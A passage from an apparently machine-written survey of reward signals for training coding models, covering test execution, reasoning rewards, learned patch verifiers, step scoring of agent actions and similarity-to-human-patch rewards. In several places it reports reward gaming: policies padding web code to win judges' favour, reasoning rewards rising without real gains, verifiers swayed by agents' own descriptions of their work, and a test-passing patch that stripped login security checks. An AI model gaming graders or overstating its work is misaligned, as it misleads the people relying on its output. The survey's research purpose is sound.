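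Running a program can also show which parts of a solution deserve credit. StepCoder updates the model only on code that the tests ran. *BoT-GRPO* (2026) turns compiler messages, style-checker warnings and a judging model's comments into penalties on particular lines, with smaller penalties for lines further away. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* describes CodePRM, which labels reasoning steps by searching over possible continuations and running the resulting code. Execution has therefore largely removed the need for people to label each step, as they did for PRM800K. The labels still depend on the tests. For example, if the task is to sort a list and keep repeated items, the plan "remove repeats, then sort" is wrong, but it would be labelled good if none of the test lists contained duplicates.

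Running code against tests is also hard to replace with the model's own confidence as a training signal. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), a model trained on test results reached 15.4% on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent competition problems, after 100 updates. A model trained to be confident in its own output had fallen to 9.3% by update 200.

### Rewarding the reasoning behind working programs

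A test result doesn't show whether the model planned its program well or arrived at it by chance. *ReCode* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds a reward for the reasoning but gives it only when the program passes every test. An earlier version of the paper called the method Posterior GRPO.

To train a reward model, they had a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model write reasoning for programming problems, then produce better and worse versions of it. The worse versions contain planted factual errors, logical gaps or broken connections between steps. The reward model learns from pairs of versions with the Bradley–Terry loss. The policy's total reward is then

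$$R=R_{\text{format}}+R_{\text{tests}}+\mathbb{1}[R_{\text{tests}}=1]\,R_{\text{reasoning}},$$

where the first two terms are 0 or 1 and the reasoning score lies between 0 and 1. With invented reasoning scores and correct formatting, three attempts might earn these rewards:

| Attempt | Reasoning score | Always adding it | Adding it only after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right program, thin reasoning | 0.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
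| Right program, careful reasoning | 0.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Wrong program, impressive reasoning | 0.9 | 1.9 | 1.0 |

Adding the reasoning score only when the code passes every test greatly reduces the reward for reasoning that looks impressive but doesn't produce a correct solution. When the score was always added, the reasoning reward rose to nearly 1 within 50 updates while performance on LiveCodeBench stagnated. Weighting the score by the fraction of tests passed also did worse than requiring a full pass.

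Fan and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and averaged nine scores from four families of coding benchmarks.

| Training | Average |
|---|---|
| None | 50.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.1% |
| Tests only | 54.9% |
| Tests and reasoning | 58.5% |

Training on tests alone produced just over half of the improvement. In one example, the reasoning of the model trained on tests alone left out negative inputs, while the other model's reasoning covered them from the start. On mathematics, the same approach raised another model's average from 48.0% to 51.5%, although the gain on AIME, the smallest of the three benchmarks, was two questions.

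The reasoning reward came from a fairly weak judge, which chose the better reasoning in 62.6% of 219 hand-checked pairs, where guessing would give 50%. This matters most when every program in a group passes. In a group of two, reasoning scores of 0.50 and 0.52 would become advantages of −1 and +1, so a trivial or mistaken difference can produce a full-sized update. Requiring programs to pass the tests before they earn the reasoning reward is also only as reliable as the tests, since a faulty program that passes still earns it.

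A separate comparison on LiveCodeBench suggests that compiler feedback gives much of the same benefit. After 400 updates, StepCoder's compiler-based reward reached 24.1%, *ReCode* 25.3% and the two together 27.1%. If the test had 166 problems, as the percentages suggest, *ReCode* solved two more than StepCoder, and the combination solved three more than *ReCode*. The evidence covers policies of up to 7 billion parameters and outputs of up to about 4,000 tokens.

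### Choosing among patches

In ordinary use, nobody has written tests for the fix an agent is about to make, so if the agent proposes several patches, something else has to choose between them. *R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of doing this on SWE-bench Verified. The first kept the patches that broke the fewest existing tests, then picked the one that passed the most new tests written by a model. The second used a learned verifier, which read the agent's whole record of work and estimated the probability that the patch was right.

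The agent solved 34.4% of tasks with a single attempt, and at least one of 26 attempts was correct on 64.4%. Choosing among the attempts with either model-written tests or a learned verifier levelled off at 42–43%, while combining the two reached 51%. Model-written tests often can't separate patches because several patches pass the same tests. The learned verifier can separate them, but its scores sometimes depend on style, or on what the agent wrote about its work, instead of on the patch.

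Learned verifiers have since improved. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) trained a verifier on records of agents' attempts, labelled by whether the patches passed tests. When the verifier chose among 32 attempts, one Qwen model's score rose from 51.6% to 62.0% and a stronger one's from 67.0% to 74.6%. Verifiers trained on fewer than 5,000 examples could do worse as the number of attempts grew.

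A verifier that chooses well can still be a poor reward. Shum and colleagues trained policies on two verifiers that improved selection by 4.7 and 4.5 points, but one policy improved steadily while the other collapsed. Selection depends only on which patch scores highest, whereas training uses the scores of all the attempts. The verifier that worked as a reward was 9.5 percentage points more likely to score a successful attempt above a failed one, and its scores were about three times closer to the true chances of success. Adding the finished verifier's scores to test results in training improved the policy by 3 points over training on tests alone.

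Choosing between attempts helps less as single attempts get better. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to pick one of three patches written by different models. It reached 78.2% on SWE-bench Verified, seven more tasks out of 500 than the 76.8% from always using the best of the three models. Picking a correct patch whenever there was one would have reached 84.4%.

Some teams use judges to avoid running code. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) notes that tests can require a separate software environment for every task. *SWE-World* (2026) trains a model to predict the test results instead. The model writes a report on what each test would do and gives a reward of 0 if it predicts that any would fail, so the reward's reliability depends on how well the model can predict a program's behavior without running it.

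### Scoring an agent's actions

An agent working on a repository reads files, runs commands, edits code and reacts to what it finds. The tests at the end measure little of this process. In *AgentLens* (2026), 10.7% of 1,136 passing attempts on SWE-bench Verified were "lucky passes", in which the agent retried blindly, repeatedly broke working code or didn't check its work. The final patch may be fine, but such habits are risky when tests are slow or a mistake can't be undone.

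Scoring individual actions requires different rules from scoring a proof. Opening a file that turns out to be irrelevant isn't an error, so *AgentProcessBench* (2026) gives +1 to an action that advances the task, 0 to reasonable exploration and −1 to a harmful or mistaken action. It also tells judges not to use hindsight. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) scores the finished record of an attempt against a weighted rubric rather than labelling individual actions, which can distinguish between two failed attempts if one came closer to the faulty code.

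The clearest gain from step labels comes from tool use. *ToolComp* (Nath, Raja and colleagues, 2025) contains 485 tasks that require several tools, such as a search engine, a calculator and Python. People marked each of the model's steps and corrected any wrong ones before the model continued, so later steps built on correct work. To train reward models, the researchers generated similar data with GPT-4o instead of human annotators. Each reward model then chose among 30 attempts by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The outcome model chose correctly 23.9% of the time and the process model 42.7%. With a fine-tuned Llama, the process model reached 60.3%, about 11 points ahead of the outcome model.

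Showing the process model what each tool returned raised its accuracy from 55.4% to 60.3%, which makes sense because a search is hard to judge without its results. Scoring the thought, the choice of tool and its input separately lowered accuracy to 49.5%. The rule for combining step scores had a far larger effect than either of these changes.

| Rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Highest step score | 60.3% |
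| Average | 25.7% |
| Lowest step score | 23.7% |
| Product | 23.1% |

Taking the lowest step score or the product of the scores works well for mathematics, but here it penalises an agent that makes a mistake and recovers. The highest score usually falls on a late step, when the agent is recognisably close to an answer. The winning process model may therefore work partly as an outcome model that also benefited from step labels. It would have done worse than the ordinary outcome model with any of the other rules, and Nath and colleagues compared the rules on the same tasks they used for the main result. They didn't train a policy on these scores. The highest score would probably make a poor reward, since one convincing step could earn a high reward despite any number of bad ones.

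For very long tasks, tests can themselves provide step scores. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) divides a project into a series of large requests, each with a budget of several hours, and tests the code after every request. The agent must build on its own earlier code, but it can still score on later requests after failing one. This is a benchmark, but the same design could give a policy several rewards during a project instead of one at the end.

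### Rewarding similarity to a human patch

Public repositories contain millions of human fixes, most of them without an environment for running tests. *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) uses such fixes as demonstrations. The model's patch scores −1 if it is badly formatted. Otherwise it scores from 0 to 1 based on how closely its text matches the human patch, computed as twice the number of matching characters divided by the total length of both texts.

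Suppose the human fix for the sorting function is `return sorted(xs)`. The faulty `return sorted(set(xs))` contains all 17 characters of the fix among its 22, so it scores 34/39, or 0.87. A correct alternative copies the list, sorts the copy and returns it:

```
xs = list(xs)
xs.sort()
return xs
```

It scores only 0.36. The reward is much higher for the faulty version, because one extra word can change what a program does, while a complete rewrite can leave its behaviour unchanged. *A Survey of LLM-based Automated Program Repair* (2025) raises the same objection. Many real patches also differ from the reference without being wrong. Of the 169 SWE-smith patches that behaved differently from the reference fix on a described case, Rajan's reviewing model classified 91 as harmless.

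Even so, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that Wei and colleagues trained this way solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified, a strong result for its size in February 2025. It also improved at mathematics and other tasks outside its training, while a model fine-tuned on related data got worse on average. To reach 41.0%, however, the system wrote 500 patches for each task and used generated tests to choose one. Similarity to the human patch may be useful in training mainly because most fixes are small and an attempt that edits the right lines already resembles that patch.

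*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that a language model's judgement of whether two patches mean the same thing was a better reward than text similarity. Similarity scores below 0.5 gave unreliable guidance, and the correct rewrite above scores in that range. Tests can also filter demonstrations. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on 3,321 successful attempts by a Claude model, which raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 7.0% to 34.4%. Leaving out Claude's written thoughts reduced the score to 30.4%.

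### Security, design and other things tests miss

Replacing every variable name in a program with a random letter makes the program much harder to maintain but doesn't change its test results. Tests also miss poor structure and duplicated code. Style checkers catch some of these faults, but a reader still has to judge whether the design is good.

One patch in Rajan's audit passed its tests even though it removed security checks from a login service. Dedicated security tests could catch such faults, but they are hard to write. *AuraForge* (2026) examined 179 wrong verdicts from security tests. Human-written tests raised 106 false alarms and missed 30 insecure programs, while model-written tests raised 18 and missed 25. Several kinds of error arose because the test's author had only one implementation in mind.

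For web pages, the Qwen team found that judges that read the code and looked at screenshots gave higher scores to longer code, and policies learned to pad their code. A replacement judge plans clicks and other actions, runs them in a browser and scores recordings of what happens. Using this judge as a training reward gave better results without the growth in length. Fine-tuning another model on the best of four attempts, as chosen by this judge, raised that model's score in a human evaluation from 78 to 84.

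The team also used programmers' replies to a coding assistant as a signal, since users can object to anything from a bug to a confusing design. A language model labelled more than 535,000 exchanges. Excluding opening requests, 20.0% of users' messages were negative and only 3.5% were positive, because satisfied users mostly moved on to the next request. Training on these labels improved results on five internal benchmarks, by 13.3 points on one. The signal depends on users noticing what is wrong, so someone whose lists never contain duplicates wouldn't complain about a sorting function that drops them.
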